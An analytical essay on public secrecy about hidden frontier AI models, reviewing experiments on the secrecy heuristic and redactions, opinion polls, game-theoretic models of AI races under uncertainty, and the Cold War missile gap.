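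A lead of years is much harder to support. At the old, slower rate of progress, a gap of 0.06 equals almost three years, but the public will wait that long for an equivalent model only if progress slows down again. The better argument for a long lead is that a company might have an advance in RL that its loss curve doesn't show. AECI should detect such an advance because it scores finished models, and METR saw the scores of Anthropic's internal models. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with no sign of a system far ahead of the others. There is no equivalent public analysis of OpenAI's finished internal models. Loss curves from Google and xAI would help, and thezvi has called on Google to publish one.

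Publishing the figures corrected the rumours about size. Two days before Axios reported that the hidden models were "far more powerful", OpenAI had charted one of them on the same scale as the models people already knew. After that, nobody could reasonably say that OpenAI's internal base models were ordinary products under another name, or that they were generations beyond anything on sale.

METR's report estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, which mostly confirmed the alarm about speed. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration before the report. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher known for careful forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Anthropic had publicly estimated at least 1.5 six weeks before the report. The outsiders who had paid closest attention had guessed too low, whereas rumours usually exaggerate. After the report,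 many people moved up their forecasts of when AI would be able to improve itself without human help.

The companies chose what to publish and when. Anthropic told METR in early November that the details would help competitors, then published its loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published first and several researchers had publicly asked Anthropic to do the same. thezvi had thought that stock market rules might prevent Anthropic from publishing before 14 December, when its quiet period after the listing ended, but Kaplan's post came out ten days earlier. So competition and public pressure can lead a company to publish figures it had considered too sensitive to share, but only those it decides it no longer needs to keep secret.

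## Experiments and surveys on how people judge secret information

Even after the disclosures of November 2026, much of what the public hears about hidden AI comes from people who say they know more than they can show. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people judge secret information, using spy-era memos and foreign wars instead of AI. In some experiments secrecy made information more convincing, and in others it made people suspicious or disapproving.

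### The secrecy heuristic

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to judge information as better because it is labelled secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) named it in *The Secrecy Heuristic* and tested it in three experiments on American foreign policy.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 97 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research, each participant played a State Department adviser and recommended whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians running for office. Participants read one good thing and one bad thing about each politician, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the bad information was classified and the good information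 widely available, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 (strongly against supporting him) to 5 (strongly in favour), the first group averaged 2.53 and the second 3.01.

The secrecy label moved people from neutral to mildly opposed, a shift of about 12% of the scale. They may not have thought the secret information was more accurate. A secret scandal could still come out and embarrass whoever backed the candidate, while one that voters know about may already have done its damage. A sensible adviser might therefore give the secret information more weight even if both pieces were equally reliable.

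In the second experiment, the researchers asked directly about quality. They gave 56 students at the University of Colorado two real papers from 1995 on whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper favoured intervening, and the paper from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, opposed it. Every student read both, but only one, chosen at random, carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret papers and 6.93 for public ones on an 11-point scale.

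That average hides a large difference between the two papers. According to the press account, the NSC paper scored 8 with the stamp and 6.89 without it. If the two groups of students were the same size, the scores for the State Department paper must have been

$$\text{secret: } 2 \times 7.46 - 8 = 6.92 \qquad \text{public: } 2 \times 6.93 - 6.89 = 6.97$$

The stamp raised the NSC paper's rating by more than a point but did not raise the State Department paper's. This calculation relies on two secondhand accounts and could be slightly off, but it fits badly with the researchers' newspaper article, which said that most people preferred whichever paper had been classified. Secrecy may seem more natural, and so more impressive, when it comes from the White House than from diplomats. With about 28 students in each group, the difference could also reasonably be due to chance.

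The third experiment used a single document, a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' description. Some participants read that the memo had been secret and for the council's exclusive use, and others read that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions based on it to be wiser. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003. A correlation of that size reaches that p-value with about 50 people, so this sample was probably small too.

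The results of all three experiments are in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But the effects are modest, the samples are small, and one of the two papers in the second experiment seems to show no effect. I think the secrecy heuristic is plausible but not established.

### Whether trusting secrets is a mistake

In The New York Times, the researchers wrote that people "inflate the value" of secret information simply because it is secret. A commenter on Richey's post objected to calling this a bias. He signed himself Dick Heuer, the name of a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the mental errors of intelligence analysts. He argued that showing a bias would require evidence that secret information is more often wrong than public information, which the experiments didn't look for.

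Commenters on Schneier's post argued that secret information might be better because officials may be franker in memos they don't expect outsiders to read, and because a classified paper can draw on secret sources as well as every public one. Travers and colleagues accept that secret information is sometimes better, but they think people turn this experience into a general rule and apply it where it doesn't hold.

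How far the rule holds depends on what agencies classify. If they classify nearly everything, good and bad documents are about equally likely to be secret, and the label is almost no guide to quality. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the US government created 92 million classified documents in fiscal year 2011, up from six million a year when Daniel Patrick Moynihan published his book on secrecy in 1998. Professionals may be no better at allowing for this. The National Intelligence University (2021), which trains American intelligence officers, published a paper claiming that US agencies prefer classified to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. This is an insider's judgement and not an experiment, but analysts can at least read the documents.

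### "If you knew what I know"

Travers and colleagues gave everyone who rated the 1978 memo the same text and varied only the story about its past. The result is therefore evidence about secret information that people can read, whereas an official who says "if you knew what I know, you would agree with me" refers to secret information without showing it.

The effect is then hard to predict. The label might influence listeners more, because there is no weak argument to put them off, or less, because they have nothing to rate. The speaker matters as well. In the experiments, a researcher with no stake in Peruvian jets supplied the label, whereas an official or an AI company supplies its own and may gain from being believed. Many people also have fixed opinions about AI, whereas the researchers chose obscure topics so that participants wouldn't have them, as a commenter who had read the full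 paper pointed out on Schneier's blog.

A speaker who discloses only part of the secret information can choose what to leave out. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war, the Bush administration published a summary of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that left out every dissent, as Dudding recounts in the Yale Law Journal. The public could read the summary but could not know what was missing. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) argues that if the secrecy heuristic makes secret advice seem more credible, officials have a reason to keep their advice secret even when nothing in it is sensitive.

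### When people can see that something is missing

A visible gap in a document can have the opposite effect to a declassification stamp. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) studied the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators blamed fuel vapour in a tank, but a theory persists that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

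In spring 2014 the researchers recruited 2,524 people on Mechanical Turk and had them all read a balanced paragraph about the two explanations. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that the government seemed to be withholding something although no words were missing. A control group read recipes. All three groups then rated five statements about the crash, such as that the government was covering up its cause. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant more belief in the conspiracy.

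| What people read | Average belief in the conspiracy |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 |
| The same documents without boxes | 2.32 |

The unredacted documents made people less suspicious. The redacted documents had no reliable effect compared with the recipes, so the redactions cancelled most of the evidence's effect. A second experiment gave the same result. The researchers had expected redactions to work mainly on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, but found no such difference. They also concluded that the effect did not come from the government's failure to give a specific reason for the redactions.

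The effect is small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and all three averages are on the sceptical side of the scale. The boxes made the government's evidence less reassuring but did not turn people into believers.

Much of METR's report on Anthropic is also redacted. If the effect carries over, readers will discount any reassurance in it, even though METR saw the redacted text. Most people hear about redactions from the news without seeing the document, and Nyhan and colleagues did not test news stories. But a claim of a hidden lead is more like their redacted documents than the 1978 memo, because the important part is still secret.

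### Secret operations and public approval

In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Myrick tested whether Americans mind when their government acts in secret. In November 2018 she ran three survey experiments, each with about 1,000 US adults. Participants read about two invented foreign crises, one with a brutal dictator and one with a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government helped one side in each crisis, and in one of the two it "kept the operation completely secret from the American public". Participants rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

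The table gives the change in the rating, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before people knew the outcome | Secrecy, after they knew it | Success instead of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Secret or public operation | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2: As 1, but some read that over 80% of the public opposed interfering | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3: As 1, but experts agreed that secrecy wouldn't affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

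People disapproved of secrecy, but they cared far more about whether the operation worked. In the third experiment, the government hid the operation for no military reason, and the disapproval was stronger and more lasting. Myrick also tested whether people disapproved more of secrecy when it involved soldiers or when most of the public opposed the policy, and found no good evidence of either.

Secrecy mattered even less when Myrick repeated the first experiment on another 1,000 people, giving them the whole story at once and asking only once. This makes it less likely that people in the first experiment gave the outcome so much weight only because they had just read it and had to answer the same question again.

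People also judge secrecy by the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which people generally disliked secret negotiations by governments. They were more accepting if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made agreement more likely, and less accepting if the government was avoiding criticism at home. AI companies usually say they are protecting sensitive information, as Anthropic did for its redactions to METR's report. People will probably tolerate those redactions if they believe that explanation, but not if they think the company is avoiding criticism.

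Secrecy raised ratings in the experiments by Travers and colleagues and lowered them in Myrick's, but the two teams mostly measured different things. Travers and colleagues asked how good a piece of information was, and Myrick asked whether people approved of a hidden action. Myrick's results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the secrecy heuristic, since someone can think secret information is accurate and still resent a secret action.

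The results come closest to conflicting over the 1978 memo, where people viewed a decision more favorably because it rested on secret information. But in that case the government was concealing its reasons, not the decision. The memo was also decades old and no longer secret, whereas Myrick's participants were judging a government that kept information from people like them. People who read the memo may also have taken secrecy as a sign of competence. In Myrick's experiments, once participants knew the outcome, they no longer had to guess about competence, so secrecy could only count against the government.

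These results suggest that people would think a secret government AI more capable than the same system described openly, and would disapprove of the concealment until they heard that it had worked. Belief in a hidden lead and anger about it could therefore change independently. A survey that asked only whether people were worried would not distinguish the two.

### Officials without names

Officials often reveal part of a secret to a reporter without giving their names. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls this quasi-secrecy and tests it in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages from identifiable officials, because they led people to infer that the action was succeeding. Neither the source's politics nor the audience's explained the effect.

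This fits Myrick's finding that people care most about success. If they can't see the outcome, they look for hints, and an official who talks without permission may seem to give one.

The sources in the Axios report of November 2026 were also unnamed, but they were alarmed. If anonymity makes people think that a speaker has real inside information, it might make warnings more persuasive too. But people may accept an anonymous message mainly when it is reassuring. The experiments only tested reassuring messages, so they don't show which of these is true.

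### What polls have asked

The files Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The Pew Research Center and The Washington Post surveyed 1,004 adults that June, and 56% said this was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Travers and colleagues suggested that the programme's secrecy may have led people to assume it was valuable.

Partisanship explains at least as much of people's views on NSA surveillance as secrecy does. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, The Washington Post and ABC News asked about an earlier secret NSA programme, in somewhat different words, and 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found it acceptable. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found the later programme acceptable. Both programmes had been secret, so secrecy can't explain why the parties' positions reversed.

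Polls on covert action show less tolerance, at least when people haven't heard the result. Myrick collected three, from 1985, 1990 and 2012, and support for covert action was low in each. In the 2012 poll, 1,000 US adults said how far the United States should go to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and more supported direct military action than covert action. Myrick points out that people may have doubted that covert action would work, so the polls alone can't show that they objected to the secrecy.

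In 2019, Gallup asked American adults about a suspicion closer to the one about AI, and 68% said the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling them. In the same year, 60% told Gallup that human activity or natural phenomena explained all UFO sightings. At least a quarter of adults must have held both views, so many people who think the government is hiding something don't think it is hiding aliens. Similarly, a poll finding that most people think the government knows more about AI than it admits would not show that they believe in a secret superintelligence. They would be right that the government knows more, because officials test unreleased models.

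In 2016, Chapman University asked about 1,500 American adults whether the government was concealing what it knew about various events, including the 9/11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. About a third agreed that it was concealing what it knew about the "North Dakota crash", an event the researchers had made up. If a third of respondents also agreed that the government was hiding superior AI, their answers might reflect only a general distrust of the government.

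Survey questions about AI have mostly concerned trust. In a Pew survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. These answers don't show what people think the companies are hiding. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may suspect that it secretly has a frightening model, or may think that talk of such a model is marketing.

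None of these polls included a question about whether a government or a company has AI far beyond the public frontier. All of them predate the companies' disclosures of late 2026, so opinion may have changed. A useful poll would specify who has the AI and how far ahead it is, for example "Does the US government have AI at least two years ahead of anything the public can use?" It would also include an invented system, as Chapman's list did, to show how many people agree with any claim they are shown.

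### An experiment on hidden AI

None of the experiments above tested a claim about AI, so applying them to hidden models is guesswork. An inexpensive experiment could test this directly. Participants would read one paragraph about what an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. The researchers would randomly describe the system as on sale, used inside a company but unreleased, or classified, or would not mention its status. Half the participants in each group would also see a test score, and the other half would see the score blacked out. All participants would then estimate how many months the system was ahead of the best public model and how likely the description was to be true, and judge whether the owner was right to act as it did.

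Travers and colleagues compared secret information with public information, so they couldn't tell whether "secret" raised people's opinion of a document or "public" lowered it. Including a group with no stated status can separate the two effects.

The samples would have to be much larger than theirs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

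$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For an effect as small as that of the black boxes, $d = 0.15$, this gives about 700 per group, or 5,600 for the eight groups. With 28 people per group, as in the Peru experiment, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more.

A second part could answer Heuer's objection by using claims whose accuracy is known. Researchers could collect obscure claims, both accurate and exaggerated, about older models that were once secret, and attach the labels at random. If the "classified" label made people worse at telling accurate claims from exaggerated ones, it would be misleading them. If it only made them trust both kinds more, the harm would depend on how many real claims of that kind are true.

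The researchers should also ask participants to act on their estimate. They could tell some participants that the system belongs to China and others that it belongs to an American company, then have everyone divide a fixed budget between building AI faster and testing it for safety. A "classified" label might make the system seem a year further ahead without changing how people divide the budget. That would suggest that secrecy affects what people believe about a rival but doesn't make them more eager to race it.

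## Formal models of racing against a rival of unknown strength

The experiments on secrecy measured what people think of hidden things, while game theorists have studied how competitors respond to them. Game theorists write down what each side knows, wants and can choose, then calculate what a rational player would do. Their calculations show that "secrecy makes races worse" follows from some plausible assumptions but not from others, though they can't show how frightened officials really behave.

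### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main variables:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability. Chance sets it, and every value between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, is equally likely.
- $s$ is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
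- $e$ is enmity, from 0 to 1. It measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works safely.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill $c$ minus its level of precaution $s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a rival's does, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when the maximum skill $\mu$ is large, but recklessness does when $\mu$ is small.

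Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety and wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now $\varepsilon$ more likely to fail. Safety settles where the gain equals the cost:

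$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. In all three settings, $s$ cannot exceed 1.

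For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Maximum capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance was always safest, and called this "the curse of too much information". This result has little to do with the secrecy that AI companies practise, because a company with a hidden model knows how good the model is. The relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where the results are mixed. Between bitter enemies, publishing everyone's capability never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. With milder enmity, publishing makes the race safer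 when $\mu$ is small and more dangerous when $\mu$ is large.

When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of this falls quickly as $\mu$ grows. When everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, and the probability of this falls much more slowly.

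### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed the stronger side to lose. They had two states race for a dangerous military technology and kept most of the earlier assumptions. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the states' scores, state 1 wins with probability

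$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_1 - k_2))}$$

The parameter $m$ is called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if $m = 1$, 65% if $m = 6$ and 88% if $m = 20$.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a bigger chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure helps. States that learn they are far apart in capability relax, but those that learn they are close cut corners to win. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, $m$, is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. The extra danger fades at the extreme where the highest score always wins, for which the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues would give a risk of 49.5% with either public or private knowledge.

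Disclosure eases a race when luck matters a lot, and intensifies it when rivals are close and a small lead nearly decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high near the end. They also think that states expressing confidence in rapid progress probably believe the race is decisive. A rumour that somebody is about to reach superintelligence could therefore do harm both by making the rival look stronger and by making a small lead look more valuable.

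They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so safety falls. AI companies seem closer to this case, since a company that is behind still runs powerful models internally.

### Seeing a rival's progress late

Both models treat a race as a single choice, whereas companies watch and respond to each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the danger rises as the gap widens.

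A simplified version with a fixed rate of disaster, $\lambda$, shows what is at stake. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$. If both keep level with safety research, profits grow at only $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but there is no disaster. Both firms are better off pacing together when

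$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

If profits would grow 10% a year in a race and safety research advances at half of top speed, the threshold is a 5% chance of disaster a year.

Firms may race even when both would be better off pacing themselves. When the danger is low, they race, and when it is high, both always racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

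Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their internal models until deployment. If both have been keeping pace with safety research and one secretly starts to race, it gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before anyone can react, where $L$ is the lag before rivals see a new capability. If safety research moves at half of top speed ($g = 1/2$) and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. A longer lag increases the gain from cheating and makes a slowdown harder to sustain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves partly remedy this, since they can reveal progress before a release does.

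This is the clearest formal support for the view that secrecy makes races worse, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that models can do damage before they are deployed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms deciding when to stop for good. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

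### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Some governments want their rivals to be unsure how strong they are. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a small power that may try to build advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The attempt is expensive and can fail. Inspectors could determine without error whether the small power is armed, but it can refuse to admit them. The big power's leader might be a dove, a hawk, or an opportunist who attacks only if he thinks the small power is unarmed.

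With full disclosure, an unarmed country invites attack by opportunists, so the small power always tries to arm itself. If it doesn't reveal whether it is armed, some opportunists hold back, and the small power has less need for real weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It can reduce the spread of weapons so much that the big power is better off not knowing, whatever its leader's type. But some opportunists guess wrong and attack an armed country.

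The result holds only when weapons are expensive but still worth building. If the small power wouldn't build them even in full view, the big power has nothing to gain from ambiguity. If they are so cheap that it would very probably build them anyway, opportunists prefer inspections.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that a government that can't afford a frontier model might benefit from rumours that it has one, and that forcing it to reveal the truth could push it to build one. But the formal model is about deterring an attack and leaves out accidents during development, so it is only a loose guide to an AI race.

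Uncertainty about motives can be far more harmful. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) models two players who each have a small chance of wanting new weapons regardless of what the other does, and who otherwise prefer that neither buys them. A nervous player arms in case its rival wants weapons regardless, which gives a calmer player a reason to arm too. Under some conditions, an arms race becomes certain. If players who want weapons regardless are rare enough, letting the two sides talk first can bring the chance of a race close to zero.

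### Why rivals misstate their strength

Talks between rivals are less useful when the subject is their own strength. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One answer is that they hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter challengers or win concessions. It may also hide its strength, because revealing it would expose a weakness or ruin a surprise attack.

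If a state demanded less of any rival that claimed to be strong, every rival would claim to be strong, whether or not it was, and the state would learn nothing from the claim. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from the Russians.

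Fearon's solution is a signal that a weaker state would find too burdensome to send. In AI, a result that outsiders can check serves a similar purpose. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of Anthropic's capabilities than any announcement could be, since a much weaker system probably could not have helped to produce it.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which the ability to send truthful signals backfires. An AI system learns whether a defender is strong and can prove it to a potential attacker. When the defender is strong, the system has every reason to reveal this, because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker can therefore infer from the system's silence that the defender is weak. On average, the defender is worse off than without the system, and would gain by committing it to silence in advance.

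Disclosure also doesn't solve Fearon's other main cause of war, states' inability to trust each other to keep a bargain once power shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that this problem is the bigger danger as one state approaches superintelligence. A state that knew its rival was about to reach superintelligence might have more reason to strike first than one that had only heard rumours.

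### Players who are ignorant but never deluded

In Fearon's model, rational states can disagree about their relative strength only if they have different information. He accepts that leaders may also disagree because of nationalist emotion, or because the world is too complicated to assess, but he doesn't count those as rational explanations. Many claims of a hidden lead fall into these categories. People who say the military is decades ahead usually rely on a striking anecdote, and they have no better information than the people who doubt them.

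The race models leave out consistently mistaken beliefs about a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' private setting, a team doesn't know its rival's strength but does know the correct range of possible strengths, so its guesses would be right on average over many races. In the ambiguity model, doubt deters an attack only because the small power does sometimes build weapons. If it never did, nobody would believe a rumour that it had.

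Teams in the private setting don't behave differently when they all imagine a wider range of rivals, because the formula $s = x/(en-e+1)$ doesn't contain $\mu$, the maximum capability. With two teams, if one thinks its rival's capability could be anywhere up to 4 when the true maximum is 2, it believes that it is half as likely to win and that cutting a corner is half as likely to change who wins. The two effects cancel, so the team behaves as it would with the correct range. In this model, a vague fear of strong rivals changes nothing, though a belief that a particular rival is slightly ahead can change a great deal.

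Other omissions matter for hidden AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues take budgets as fixed, although a rumour about a rival is a strong argument for a larger budget. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes the size of the frontrunner's lead as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and lists this as a limitation. All these models also assume that the rival exists, so they don't cover a country racing against a secret project that isn't real.

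### An illustration: two teams and a false rumour

In an invented example, team A has capability 2.0, team B has 0.9, enmity is 0.8, and the highest score wins. With full precautions, A scores 1.0, which B can't match even if it takes none. If A knows this, it takes full precautions and wins safely.

Now suppose A hears a rumour that B's capability is 2.4 and assumes that B is taking full precautions. B's score would be 1.4, so A could win only by cutting its safety to just below 0.6. That gives A an expected payoff of about 0.6, against 0.2 for letting B win. A cuts its safety and wins, as it would have without the rumour, but now with a 40% chance of disaster.

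A stronger rumour has the opposite effect. If A thinks B's capability is 2.9, A would have to cut its own safety below 0.1 to win. Winning that way is worth less to A than the 0.2 it gets from losing to a careful rival, so A gives up.

| What A believes | What A does | Who wins | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1.1 ahead (true) | Full precautions | A | 0% | 1.0 |
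| B is 0.1 ahead | Safety just below 0.9 | A | 10% | 0.9 |
| B is 0.4 ahead | Safety just below 0.6 | A | 40% | 0.6 |
| B is 0.7 ahead | Safety just below 0.3 | A | 70% | 0.3 |
| B is 0.9 ahead | Quits | B | 0%, if B sees this and takes full precautions | 0.2 |

A gives up once it thinks B's lead is greater than the enmity between them, here 0.8. With enmity at 0.3, A would give up once it thought B was more than 0.3 ahead, so teams that hate each other more keep racing at larger gaps. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar split in a fuller model of states adopting a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the state behind isn't very capable, the state behind does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

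B might also gain by lying about its strength. Its payoff is 0.2 if A knows the truth. If A believes that B is 0.4 ahead, B's payoff falls to 0.12, because A's AI is then less likely to work. But if A quits, B can win with full precautions and get 1. So a modest exaggeration hurts B, while one large enough to make A quit helps it, provided that A believes it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that Soviet leaders hoped for such a retreat when they boasted about their missiles in the 1950s, but the Americans built more missiles instead.

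The danger in the illustration would be greater if A didn't assume that B is careful. In the equilibrium for fully informed teams, the leader cuts corners to protect its lead, and the runner-up cuts more. If A expected B to cut corners this way while 0.4 ahead, A would choose a safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. The result for quitting also depends on B knowing that A has stopped. If A stops in secret, B doesn't know that it can slow down and still win, so it wins with whatever safety it chose while it thought it was losing.

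Exaggerating the leader's advantage can make a race safer when the teams are nearly level. If the true gap is 0.1 and both teams know it, the leader's safety is $0.1/0.8$, or about 0.13, and disaster is very likely. If the runner-up wrongly thinks it is 0.9 behind and openly quits, the leader can take full precautions.

### When disclosure calms a race

The theoretical case that secrecy makes races worse is strongest for competitors who would rather slow down together but fear that the other side is cheating. Hiding progress makes cheating advantageous, so showing internal capabilities promptly helps them keep to a slower pace. Theory does not support the claim as a general rule.

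If competitors don't want to slow down, the effect of disclosure depends on what it reveals. Proof of a wide gap should calm both sides, since the one behind can't catch up by cutting corners and the one ahead doesn't need to cut them. It should help most when the frightened side is actually ahead, as in the illustration. Proof that rivals are nearly level is likely to make things worse if a small lead is decisive. Disclosure may also lead a weak state that had been protected by doubt about its strength to start building what it had only hinted at. Outsiders always have to be able to check the disclosure, because competitors have reasons both to overstate and to understate their strength.

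The measured leads among AI companies are a matter of months, so the companies are close rivals, which is the dangerous case. If they publish figures without agreeing to slow down, each learns how little it would have to sacrifice to get ahead. If they do agree, each could use the same figures to check that the others are complying.

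## Historical cases of overestimated and underestimated rivals

The race models assume that each side's guesses about its rival are right on average, but governments have misjudged their rivals for years at a time. Some of the records are now open, so historians can compare what officials believed with what the rival had.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, a difference that politicians called the missile gap.

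The American intelligence agencies pool their views in a joint estimate, where any agency that disagrees can add a footnote. In March 1957 they admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that "positive intelligence is minimal" on Soviet missiles. That December, in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they forecast that the Soviets would have ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later and 500 two or three years after the first ten. They had evidence of four launches from the new Soviet test range. Two of those had carried satellites, and an intelligence officer on the Joint Staff thought the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches.

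The agencies had picked the numbers 100 and 500 as yardsticks, and they repeated them in August 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. According to a footnote, the numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do, and were not an estimate of what the Soviets would build. People then compared what the Soviet Union could deploy with what the United States planned to deploy, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out, so the Soviets were bound to look ahead.

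The table shows how forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers changed. The actual numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history.

| Date and source of the forecast | 1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | | | 400 |
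| August 1960, Air Force | | | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | | | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

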